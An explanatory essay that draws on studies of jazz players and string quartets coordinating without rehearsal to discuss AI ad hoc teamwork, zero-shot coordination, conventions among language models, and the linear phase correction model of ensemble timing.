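# What musicians coordinating without rehearsal can teach about AI ad hoc teamwork

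## What ad hoc teamwork is, and what musicians do without rehearsal

Jazz musicians who have never met often play together for several hours without rehearsal and with little or no written music. The sociologists Becker and Faulkner, in *Do You Know . . . ?*, describe how they talk before a number. One player asks whether the others know a song, somebody says no and suggests another, and once they agree on one they may still have to settle the key and tempo. Then they play, usually well enough to satisfy the audience and whoever hired them.

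In AI research, ad hoc teamwork means that an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) cooperates with people or other agents it did not train with and could not agree on a strategy with beforehand. This is hard to engineer, but musicians do it for a living, under conditions that let psychologists measure how they coordinate.

### The problem as AI researchers pose it

In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged their field to build an agent that could work "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it had never encountered, on tasks to which every member could contribute. In their opening example, a man falls off his bicycle in a park in a foreign country and is badly hurt, and a few strangers run over to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check his breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training,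 and the helpers do not all speak the same language. A good helper has to work out what the others can do compared with herself, and how they will react to what she does next. If she knows first aid, she treats the cyclist, but if one of the others turns out to be a doctor, she leaves the treatment to the doctor and finds something else to do.

The usual way of building a team of machines avoids all this. At RoboCup, the annual robot soccer competition, one group programs the whole side, so the robots can follow "locker room agreements", plans the programmers made in advance about who goes where. Stone and colleagues imagined a pick-up game, with robots from different laboratories on the same side and no contact between their programmers. Rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from several parts of the world would be in that position, as would a new program that has to work with older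 software nobody can change. The challenge is therefore to build one good team member that can work with whatever teammates it has.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. First, the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates before the task, such as by assigning roles or training together. Second, it can influence its teammates, who may also learn during the task, but it cannot control how they behave. Third, the team shares an objective, though members may also have private objectives that do not conflict with it, such as a striker's bonus for scoring goals. The lack of control separates ad hoc teamwork from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a whole group together by trial and error, using rewards. Such groups often work well among themselves but badly with new teammates.

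Bowling and McCracken were working on the idea in 2005, before the 2010 challenge. According to Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues in *RecBayes* (2025), early methods took both the team and the task as known and only planned the agent's own moves. Later researchers tried to identify which team the agent had joined. PLASTIC, a 2017 system, did this by watching the teammates and matching their behavior to teams the agent already knew. The dominant approach now, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), is to train the agent with a large and varied population of partners. Critics object that an agent trained this way adapts poorly to partners unlike those in the population. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin also argue in *ConventionPlay* (2026) that if every training partner never changes its behavior, the agent learns always to adapt to its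 partner, even to a partner that could have switched to something better.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

Much of the difficulty of coordinating with strangers comes from conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways of doing something, and it works only if the partners choose the same one. Driving on the right is an example.

Agents acquire conventions by accident when they learn through self-play, which means playing with copies of themselves or with their training partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots that approach each other and have to swerve. Robots that train together will settle on left or right, which work equally well, and stop colliding. In cross-play, an agent plays with a partner that was trained separately. Robots paired this way crash half the time, because there is an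 even chance that one learned left and the other right.

The loss can be much greater than half. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. One kind of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same kind. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the hint as "play your second". The gap depends a good deal on how the agents are trained, though. Agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable scored 17.65 with separately trained partners.

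Hu and colleagues coined the term zero-shot coordination for the case in which agents trained separately must cooperate the first time they meet. In their example, you and a stranger each choose one of ten identical levers, and you both get a point if you choose the same one. Because you can't tell the levers apart, you can only guess, and the expected score is 0.1. Suppose one lever is now worth 0.9 instead of 1. An agent that learns by self-play still prefers a lever worth a full point, since its training partner will pick the same one. Two strangers who reason this way match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. If both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger could single out, they would score 0.9 every time. Other-play, Hu and colleagues' algorithm, finds this answer by randomly shuffling the interchangeable parts of the game during training, so that agents gain nothing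 by settling on an arbitrary choice. Adding it to the agents that had scored 2.52 in Hanabi cross-play raised their average to 15.32.

Zero-shot coordination is a narrower form of ad hoc teamwork in which an agent has no time to learn about its partner during the task, but the partner has also prepared to work with strangers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a version in which the designers may agree on a learning method, as long as each applies it independently, without sharing the random seeds that start training. In ad hoc teamwork more broadly, an agent can't rely on such preparation or agreement. Its teammate may be clumsy, stubborn or unaware of being in a team, but the agent may have time to watch and adjust.

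Agents that can talk to each other can still fail because they assume different conventions. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes, first alone and then in pairs, with each partner seeing about half the cells. Nearly all of them did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one transcript, two copies of Grok 3 failed because one gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same either way. Newer models may well do better, but in this case being identical did not give the two agents a common convention.

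### Onsets, asynchronies and roles

Researchers can measure quite precisely how closely two musicians play in time with each other. An onset is the moment a note begins, which on a digital piano is when the instrument registers a keystroke. The asynchrony is the time difference between two players' onsets that were meant to coincide. If the violin starts a note at 1,000 milliseconds and the cello starts at 1,025, the asynchrony is 25 milliseconds.

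Players in skilled ensembles stay within tens of milliseconds of one another. Ragert, Schroeder and Keller (2013), in *Knowing too little or too much*, give 30 to 50 milliseconds as the usual average, which is a tenth of a beat or less at 120 beats a minute. *Both Isochronous and Non-Isochronous Metrical Subdivision Afford Precise and Stable Ensemble Entrainment* gives 6 to 12 milliseconds for Malian jembe drumming, but these figures aren't directly comparable. They are signed averages, in which a drummer's early and late notes cancel out, so they show how far each drummer habitually sits from the group's common beat. The standard deviation measures the scatter around that average, and *Synchronization in Singing Duo Performances* cites standard deviations of 24 and 28 milliseconds for two professional string quartets.

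In both fields, a role is a part in the joint task that determines what a member does and how much the others adjust to that member. A robot takes a role when it joins a soccer team with no goalkeeper and goes to stand in goal. The first violinist in a string quartet has a role when she carries the melody and the other three players follow her timing.

### Three grades of "without rehearsal"

Musicians can play without rehearsal in quite different circumstances, depending on how much somebody has fixed before the first note.

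When musicians share a score, the composer has fixed the notes and only the partner is new. Ragert and colleagues recruited twenty pianists, who had played for sixteen years on average, and put each of them into two duos with people they had never played with. The pianists practised at home for two weeks and then recorded each piece six times, facing away from each other, with two bars of metronome before each take and no joint practice between takes. Their median asynchronies were between 14 and 36 milliseconds, in line with earlier studies of skilled duos. The researchers left six of the twenty pairs out of the timing analysis, one for a technical fault and five as outliers. The outliers almost certainly had large asynchronies, so the reported range makes the pianists look slightly better coordinated than they were. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of agents that all follow one published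 communication protocol, and Davidson and colleagues note that most attempts to combine independently built agents rely on something similar.

A shared repertoire fixes less in advance. The players know the same song's melody and chords, but nobody has written out what each of them will play. Becker and Faulkner's musicians are in this position. *Jazz improvisers' shared understanding* (Schober and Spiro, 2014) describes two experienced jazz players who were also in this position and had never played together. They were recorded on either side of a visual barrier, improvising three times on the standard "It Could Happen to You". A single pair can show what is possible, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens. An AI counterpart would be an agent that knows several conventions and has to find one its partner also knows. Sriraman and colleagues train agents for this situation, which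 they compare to a new chef joining a kitchen where the cooks' skills only partly overlap.

*What About Their Performance Do Free Jazz Improvisers Agree Upon?* describes free improvisation as playing with no script and no predetermined harmonic structure. In *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, Setzler and Goldstone (2020) studied 28 professional pianists from the New York jazz scene who had never performed with one another. The pianists were given no song form, key or tempo, only a suggested length and the instruction to improvise a compelling piece of music. They still had much in common, since all had formal training at elite conservatories and long experience of playing freely. The closest AI case is perhaps the paired language models in the maze, which had rules for moving but none for communicating.

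Playing with an unfamiliar partner, as in all of these studies, is different from playing an unrehearsed passage with a familiar one. In an influential study of ensemble timing, *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* (Wing, Endo and colleagues, 2014), two professional quartets played 48 notes of Haydn fifteen times, varying the expression each time without rehearsing or discussing it. The variations were new, but the founders of one quartet had played together for 17 years and the members of the other for 10. The study is therefore good evidence about how people correct timing errors, but weak evidence about strangers.

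Li, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, had violinists play the same Haydn excerpt with a duo they could not see and did not know. Their nine participants were amateurs, so a difference between the two studies could come from skill as easily as from familiarity.

The effects of unfamiliarity also fade quickly. Over Ragert and colleagues' six takes, the average asynchrony fell, mainly because large mistimings became rarer. The first take therefore resembles zero-shot coordination, while all six together are closer to ad hoc teamwork in the wider sense.

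### Why look to music

Glowinski, Mancini and colleagues (2013), in *The movements made by performers in a skilled quartet*, call joint musical performance a test bed for studying how people act together. One advantage is that every note has a time stamp and a known player, so a researcher can watch coordination fail and recover within a second or two, whereas a soccer match might yield a couple of goals in ninety minutes. Partners are also easy to swap. In Ragert and colleagues' design, each pianist played in two different duos, which is a human version of cross-play.

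The most useful trick is to replace the partner with a recording. Setzler and Goldstone's pianists played some duets with a live colleague and others with a "ghost", a track that another pianist had recorded in an earlier duet, without being told which was which. Li and colleagues asked their violinists after each trial whether the melody player had been live, and the violinists were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recording sounds like a partner but cannot adjust to the other player. It resembles the teammates in most ad hoc teamwork experiments, which follow simple rules or are trained agents that no longer learn, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026). Comparing live partners with recorded ones can therefore show what such experiments miss.

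Playing music together differs from most AI tasks. Musicians adjust to one another several times a second, whereas two language models solving a maze take turns and can spend as long as they like on each. The pianists in these studies had spent, on average, between sixteen and twenty-two years learning an instrument within a common tradition, and an agent may have much less in common with its partner. Band members on stage also share a goal, while Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that agents in the real world may have different goals and sometimes do better alone.

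## What strangers share before they begin

Becker and Faulkner found that musicians who play together as strangers don't all know the same songs. Both had played professionally, Becker on piano and Faulkner on trumpet, and they had assumed that knowing the same songs was what let strangers play together, until they took notes on the bandstand.

In a typical exchange, one player asks another, "Do you know 'My Romance'?" The other might answer "In E♭?", which accepts the tune and moves on to the key. If he doesn't know the tune or isn't comfortable with it, he might suggest "Let's Fall in Love" in B♭ instead. Key and tempo can also cause delays, because one player may know the tune only in G, or may not be able to play it comfortably at the speed another thinks is right. When the tune ends, they go through the same process for the next one, which a different player may not know.

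So players do share a repertoire, but each group has to find out what it is, one tune at a time. The fieldwork is good evidence of how they do that, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do it, since Becker and Faulkner don't count how often a proposal failed or a song fell apart. They also watched people who kept getting hired, so they would have seen little of players who couldn't cope.

### Degrees of knowing a tune

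According to Becker and Faulkner, musicians who say they know a tune can mean several things. One has practised the melody and harmony repeatedly. Another knows both, but not well enough to improvise on them at length. A third doesn't know the tune but can play it if someone else goes first or calls out the harmonies as they play. A fourth trusts himself to find something suitable just by listening.

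Players can get by on so little because the songs are so alike. According to Becker and Faulkner in *The Jazz Repertoire*, the most common form lasts 32 bars, in four eight-bar segments arranged AABA or ABAB, and the harmonies come from a few standard patterns. A player can describe an unfamiliar tune as "I Got Rhythm with a Honeysuckle bridge", meaning that it has the chords of "I Got Rhythm" except in the middle section, which uses those of "Honeysuckle Rose". The others can then play it if one of them knows the melody, and sometimes even if nobody does.

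Faulkner saw this work at the Egremont Inn in Massachusetts, where the guitarist wanted to play Charlie Parker's "Dewey Square". The guitarist was about to look for the sheet music for the bass player, but told him the chords of the middle section instead. They were conventional, so the bass player could play the tune without the sheet music. He did need it for another tune that evening, "Wendy".

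Players still need to know many songs. In the early 1950s Becker played at the 504 Club in Chicago for more than a year without rehearsing, and he estimates that the band played about ninety songs a night. Bruce MacLeod, who studied musicians at private parties in New York in the 1970s and 1980s, listed every tune played at nine events and calculated that a musician would have needed to know about 292 songs to play at all of them. The bands used no written music, and the leader might signal the next song only during the last few bars of the current one. One player told MacLeod that "about 90 percent" was good enough, because nobody was listening critically.

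Some of what strangers share is a set of rules for playing different parts at once. Four saxophonists who don't know each other can improvise four-part harmony because each part mostly moves in parallel with the melody and stays close to the notes of the chord. The harmony is conservative, but the parts don't clash.

### How a tune spreads

No two players have quite the same repertoire. Each starts with the popular music of his youth and adds what he learns from colleagues, printed music and recordings. Becker and Faulkner describe larger repertoires built from these personal ones. A band that plays in the same place for months develops its own list, suited to the room and its owner. The musicians of a town share a wider list, and because players move between towns, musicians also share a national and even an international one. Brazilian bossa nova entered the world repertoire in this way.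 A player who owns a "fake book", a collection of printed songs, can manage most common tunes on sight.

A tune can spread from one player to many. Someone hears it on a recording, likes it and proposes it on a job. If the others don't know it, he may teach it to them or hand out a lead sheet, which gives the melody and chords. Becker taught tunes to his saxophonist at the 504 Club by playing the melody behind him until he had it. Musicians are often glad to learn a new tune because they tire of playing the same songs, and they then take it to their other bands. Individual players also learn from the group, since somebody who arrives in a new town has to learn what the local players take for granted.

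Organisational researchers have also studied jazz. In *Jazz as a Process of Organizational Innovation*, Bastien and Hostager (1988) used a case study to examine how four jazz musicians coordinated, treating jazz as a kind of innovation in which each player invents within a group.

### From a proposal to a performance

Put in order, the field notes give a routine of about five steps.

1. Somebody proposes a tune, often with a key.
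2. The others say whether they know it. Each player now knows what the others know, where before he could only guess.
3. If somebody doesn't know it, a player offers something safer. Perhaps the safest offer of all is a blues, which has twelve bars and simple harmony. "Blues in B flat" tells the others everything they need.
4. They begin, usually with a short introduction that sets the key and tempo.
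5. They repair as they go. A player who is unsure of the harmony listens for it, or somebody tells him the chords.

The first three steps take a few seconds of talk, and they matter because a mistake about what the others know is much harder to fix once the music has started.

### The lever game without the talk

AI researchers have studied the same problem without the conversation. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two strangers must choose the same lever out of ten. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9.

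If two players use strategies π₁ and π₂, their expected score is J(π₁, π₂). Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Pulling lever 3 together scores the maximum of 1, but so does pulling lever 7 together, which is why agents trained separately match only one time in nine.

Other-play trains the agent to maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) instead of J(π₁, π₂), where φ is a random relabeling of the game that leaves all the payoffs unchanged. If the strategy is "pull lever 3", the relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that pay 1, so the average is 1/9. Only one lever pays 0.9, so every relabeling leaves it in place, and "pull the odd one out" scores 0.9. The odd lever would be the right choice at any payoff above 1/9. In practice, the programmer gives each agent its own random relabeling at the start of every training game, and the agents then learn by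 ordinary self-play.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer trains an agent with other-play, the designer of its partner can do no better than to use other-play too. The proof assumes that levers and moves have no names, so the players have no shared history to draw on. Agents trained with other-play also do fairly well with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points out of 25 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

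Like the 0.9 lever, a blues in B flat may not be anybody's first choice but is unlikely to go wrong. They are safe for different reasons. A stranger can find the 0.9 lever by studying the payoffs, but somebody who had never heard a blues couldn't work out how to play one from the name.

### Where other-play fails

Other-play protects only against the relabelings that the programmer lists. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours of the cards, which stops agents from giving a private meaning to blue or red, but not to colour hints in general. One agent trained with other-play hinted any colour to mean "play your fifth card". A partner who doesn't know that convention won't understand the hint.

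Other-play can also leave a tie between plans. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a lever game with two rounds. Each player has two levers, a match earns one point, a miss loses one, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. In the first round they can only guess. If they happen to match, they could both pull the same lever again, or they could both switch. Either plan guarantees a match in the second round, and other-play rates them equally good. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they are certain to miss. People would probably repeat, because carrying on with what just worked is familiar, but the scoring doesn't favour it.

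Players also may not see the same game. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) uses three levers with random payoffs, which each player sees with separate random errors. The lever that looks best to one may not look best to the other, and they lose 2 points if they choose different levers. This is closer to the bandstand, where musicians have only a rough idea of what the others know and get around the problem by asking.

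### What language models share

Language models do have names for things, and most learned them from much the same text, which might give them something like a common repertoire. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, any city in the world or any positive number. When the aim was to match an unseen partner's answer, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies but more often than people.

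When the models could name any positive number, they answered "1" 5.8% of the time, but this rose to 78.8% when they had to match a partner. So their agreement came from choosing an answer that stands out, which economists call a focal point, as well as from similar habits. They did worse when the goal was to give different answers. Copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. A band of such models might easily agree on a tune but struggle to take different parts.

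Shared text helps less when the obvious answer depends on local culture. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice matching questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, wrote longer and longer justifications and then often picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the list. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or exceeded human performance.

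*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failures. In its Cat & Dog game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Unless the players already agree on what the light means, Bob can only guess from it, so he will be right half the time and the pair will score zero on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points.

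Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured either meaning but used the light anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided just as plausibly that "on" naturally meant dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often when they reason for longer.

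These results are compatible with Ballestero and colleagues' if shared training text supplies a convention only where it strongly favours one answer. "Name a number" has an obvious answer, but what a light bulb signals about a cat does not. Sometimes the text supplies two answers. Hayler and colleagues had models choose between a lever with a slightly higher reward than the rest (1.01) and one marked with a big red arrow. Most models went back and forth between the two, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

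Their remedy is to give every agent the same short list of written principles. The main one is to avoid any signal that could equally well mean something else. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. But in games where they could have built a convention during play, they kept taking the safe option and never built one.

### Groups that settle on a convention

Groups of models can also form conventions through repeated contact, much as tunes spread through a town. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a name for the same thing. In one version, a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and never sees the whole group.

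*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews these experiments. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues found that groups reliably settle on one shared name. The name varies from run to run, but groups favor certain names even when the individual models don't. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examined larger groups choosing between two words. The preference grew stronger as the groups grew, and above a certain size they always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The large groups were simulated from each model's measured choices, so this has not been observed with ten thousand actual language models.

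*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that these results can't show whether models are forming a convention or reproducing a known result from descriptions of the naming game in their training text. This is a serious objection to the claim that models invent conventions by themselves. It has less force on the question of whose convention wins, at least when the names are meaningless.

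In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three models into one group. The models came from the same family but differed in strength. Each model was given a random five-letter string, which filled the memories of its agents. In all seven families tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's string. When the models were of similar size but from different families, the results were close to chance. Stronger models' strings seem to spread because those models stick more closely to whatever is most common in their own memory. This should worry anyone who hopes that the more capable partner will adapt.

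Unlike agents in a naming game, those in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) can discuss what they are doing. Two agents have to treat an imaginary alien. One sees the symptoms and the other knows the cures, and every character they send uses up time. With only 150 characters available, pairs of strong models developed codes such as "@L12gA", which stands for a whole sentence of instructions, but only if they could also talk freely between rounds about what had gone wrong. Even then, most of their attempts failed.

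Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen some of the earlier messages and actions, but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. They also asked about terms they didn't know, sometimes with a message as short as "P7?", and asked less often about terms they could work out from their parts. Llama-3.3-70B, which had never developed a code of its own, could partly learn one that a stronger model had made. Becker and Faulkner describe something quite close to this. Players can pick up a tune on the job that they couldn't have written, and a tune made from familiar parts needs less explaining.

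Some codes were much easier for a newcomer to join than others. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents succeeded in 84.8% of rounds, which rose to 97% with a newcomer. For one pair of Opus 4.7 agents, the success rate fell from 93.9% to 54.5% with a newcomer.

### Asking before assuming

The newcomers' questions are encouraging, because other experiments find that models ask too little or at the wrong times. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had models follow building instructions from two speakers. A builder could safely infer what one speaker left out, but making the same inferences with the other led to mistakes. GPT-5.1 learned to be less confident with the unreliable speaker but still asked almost no questions. Two other models did ask, nearly always when an instruction was incomplete, but they took no account of which speaker had given it. Only half of the human participants asked any questions.

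*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a related problem in models that had to work out which picture a partner was describing. The models were overconfident, and their requests for clarification didn't track how uncertain they were. The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair, because the human pairs had sixty rounds to get used to each other and the models had none.

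Stating a convention at the start, as musicians do when they call the tune and the key, may work better than waiting for confusion. In the maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 tended to open by laying out a complete coordinate system and asking for the information it lacked. On a scale where 1 is a solved maze, o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 as a pair when o3 opened and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. The second score was lower partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of gpt-4.1-mini that then continued without o3.

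### Arriving well stocked or adapting quickly

Most of what looks like quick adaptation on the bandstand depends on common ground that took the musicians years to acquire. The bass player at the Egremont Inn could manage "Dewey Square" after hearing a few chords because he already knew how such tunes go. Performances like his are therefore weak evidence that AI agents should learn to adapt quickly.

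Asking helps strangers find a tune they both know, but they still need to know enough tunes. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 tunes and each of two players knows a random 300. If one player simply starts a tune he knows, the other will know it 60% of the time. If he can offer up to three tunes and hear yes or no, they will find a shared one 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.4³ is 0.936. To do as well without asking, the second player would have to know about 470 tunes, or 170 more. But if each player knows only 25 tunes, three offers will find a shared one just 14% of the time. Real players do better than this because they tend to learn the same standards.

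Language models resemble the player with 300 tunes. They know a huge number of conventions, and in the Cat & Dog game they failed because they acted as if their partner would choose the same one. The most useful lesson for them is probably to check which convention their partner is using, and to have a safe fallback when they can't. An agent trained from scratch by other-play is more like somebody who has never heard a song. It can find the lever that differs from the others, but it is little help to a partner who already has habits. Two self-driving cars that meet in a narrow tunnel have no time to negotiate, so they would need either a shared rule or a safe default.

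Researchers have tested several parts of the musicians' routine on AI agents: the safe fallback, shared written principles, a clear opening message and questions about meaning. None of the studies above trains an agent on the exchange that Becker and Faulkner kept hearing, in which one player names something, learns that the other doesn't know it and offers something better known. Such an experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers could give two agents lists of conventions with a known overlap, vary the number of offers they may make, and see how close their results come to the arithmetic.

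## How players correct timing errors

Once strangers have started a tune, they have to stay together, even though nobody plays perfectly evenly. Suppose two players aim for the same tempo, but the gaps between each player's notes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. If neither adjusted to the other, these errors would add up, and by the 48th note the players would typically be about 100 milliseconds apart. In simulations by Wing and colleagues, a quartet that never corrected drifted further apart with every note, while even weak correction kept the timing differences between players within a stable range.

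Psychologists describe timing correction with the linear phase correction model. In this model, a player who was late on one note shortens the wait before the next by a fixed fraction of the error, called the correction gain, and a player who was early lengthens it by the same fraction.

### Tapping with a metronome

The simplest case is a person tapping in time with a metronome. Suppose it clicks every 500 milliseconds and she taps 40 milliseconds late. If she waits another 500 milliseconds, she will be 40 milliseconds late again. If she corrects half the error, a gain of 0.5, she waits 480 milliseconds and is 20 milliseconds late. In tapping experiments, people's gains typically fall between 0.2 and 0.8 (van der Steen and Keller, 2013, *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*).

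People make this kind of correction automatically, without noticing the error, although they can partly suppress it if they try. It changes only the next interval and leaves the player's internal tempo alone, which is a problem when the music changes speed. If the metronome speeds up to one click every 490 milliseconds and the tapper's internal tempo stays at 500, she falls behind until she is 20 milliseconds late on every tap, where her correction of 10 milliseconds cancels the 10 she loses each time. To catch up, she has to change her internal tempo, which van der Steen and Keller call period correction. That takes attention, and she has to notice that the metronome's tempo has changed.

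### Two players who correct each other

A metronome doesn't adjust, but another musician does. Suppose a violinist and a cellist play the same rhythm, and let A be the violin's onset minus the cello's, so that a positive A means the violin is late. The violinist has gain a and shortens her next interval by aA. The cellist, who was early, has gain b and lengthens his by bA. Together they close the gap by (a + b)A, so the next asynchrony is

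Aₙ₊₁ = (1 − a − b)Aₙ + noise.

The noise is the difference between the two players' random irregularities on that note. Only the sum of the gains matters, so two players who each correct half the error do exactly as well as a pair in which one corrects all of it and the other ignores it.

Call the sum s. Leaving out the noise, every note multiplies the asynchrony by 1 − s, and an error dies away only if that multiplier lies between −1 and 1. So s has to be more than 0 and less than 2. Here is what happens to a 40-millisecond error over the next five notes, in milliseconds:

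| Sum of gains | Multiplier | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | −32 | 25.6 | −20.5 | 16.4 | −13.1 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −48 | 57.6 | −69.1 | 82.9 | −99.5 |

A player's gain is the fraction of the timing error that the player corrects on the next note. If two players start 40 milliseconds apart and their gains add up to 1.8, they keep swapping who is early and need ten notes to get the error below 5 milliseconds. If the gains add up to 2.2, the error grows with each correction. If each player has a gain of 1, for a sum of 2, the late player hurries by 40 milliseconds and the early one waits for 40. Either correction alone would remove the error, but together they reverse it, so the players keep swapping places indefinitely.

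Real players also make new errors on every note, so the asynchrony never settles at zero. Let V be its variance once the players have settled down, and σ² the variance of the noise. New noise has nothing to do with the old asynchrony, so the two variances add:

V = (1 − s)²V + σ², which gives V = σ² / (s(2 − s)).

The variance is smallest, at σ², when s = 1, because the bottom of that fraction is largest there. At a sum of 0.5 or 1.5 the variance is a third larger, and at 0.2 or 1.8 it is 2.8 times as large. Correcting too little therefore raises the variance as much as correcting too much by the same amount. When the gains are too small, a late player stays late for several notes, whereas gains that are too large make the same player late, then early, then late again.

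### Larger groups need smaller gains

Wing and colleagues extended the model to groups. Suppose each of N players corrects towards every other player with the same gain α. A player's total correction is α times the sum of her asynchronies with the others, which equals Nα times her distance from the group's average onset. The correction therefore multiplies that distance by 1 − Nα at each note. The group settles only if α is between 0 and 2/N, and the variance is smallest when α is 1/N.

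A quartet corrects timing errors best with a gain of 0.25, meaning each player adjusts their next interval by a quarter of their timing difference from each of the others. If one player is 40 milliseconds late and the other three are together, she shortens her next interval by 10 milliseconds for each of them, or 30 in total. The others each lengthen theirs by 10 milliseconds, so all four play the next note together.

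A gain that works in one group can fail in a larger one. A gain of 0.5 is ideal for two players, but it gives four players a multiplier of −1, so their timing never settles. Ten players who use 0.25, the best gain for a quartet, have a multiplier of −1.5, and their errors grow. Wing and colleagues' proof assumes that all players have the same gain. When they simulated quartets with unequal gains, the stable range became narrower, but the best average gain stayed at about 0.25.

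Listeners apparently notice players who drift apart and stay apart more easily than players who are randomly a little out. In a separate listening study, *Perception of string quartet synchronization*, Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014) played pairs of computer-simulated performances to nine people without specialised musical training and asked which quartet was less together. When the worse quartet had the ideal gain but more random timing, listeners picked it out 75% of the time once its asynchronies had a variance of about 64 square milliseconds. When its gains were too low, a variance of about 18 was enough. The study didn't test gains above 0.25, so it is unclear how noticeable alternating errors are by comparison.

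### What two quartets did

To see whether real players behave like this, Wing and colleagues fitted the model to their recordings of the two professional quartets. In the Haydn excerpt, all four instruments play the same rhythm, with notes about 191 milliseconds apart. For each of the fifteen takes, they estimated twelve gains, one for each player towards each of the other three, by finding the values that best predicted each asynchrony from the previous one.

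The average gains were 0.185 in one quartet and 0.227 in the other, both reliably below the ideal 0.25. The first violinist in one quartet corrected only about half as much as her colleagues. If every player had their quartet's average gain, the variance would be only about 7% above the minimum in the first quartet and 1% above it in the second. Variance changes so little near the ideal gain that the players could be close to the best result without being finely tuned.

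The model explained 33.8% of the variance in the first quartet's asynchronies and 14.1% in the second's. A model with twelve adjustable parameters will explain some variance even in random data, so the researchers also fitted it to the same asynchronies in shuffled order, where it explained 10.4% and 3.9%. The difference is good evidence that players correct for timing errors on the previous note, but the model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

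Players also seem to respond only to the most recent note. Adding a correction for the note before that explained 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points more, which was not statistically significant. Players did not correct less when the notes came faster, although they had less than a fifth of a second to react.

Wing and colleagues suggest that the players corrected a little too weakly because some errors should be ignored. If a player's internal clock runs late on one note, the later notes are late too unless somebody adjusts. But if the bow lands late, the next note will be on time anyway, and correcting for the slip creates a new error. The researchers calculate that the observed gains would be about right if such slips made up around 20% of the variance in asynchrony.

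### Playing along with a recording

The two players' gains should ideally sum to 1, so a player's best gain is 1 minus her partner's. If her partner corrects half of each error, she should correct the other half, and if she is playing with a recording, which corrects nothing, she should correct the whole error. The model predicts that musicians will correct more when they play with a recording than with a live partner.

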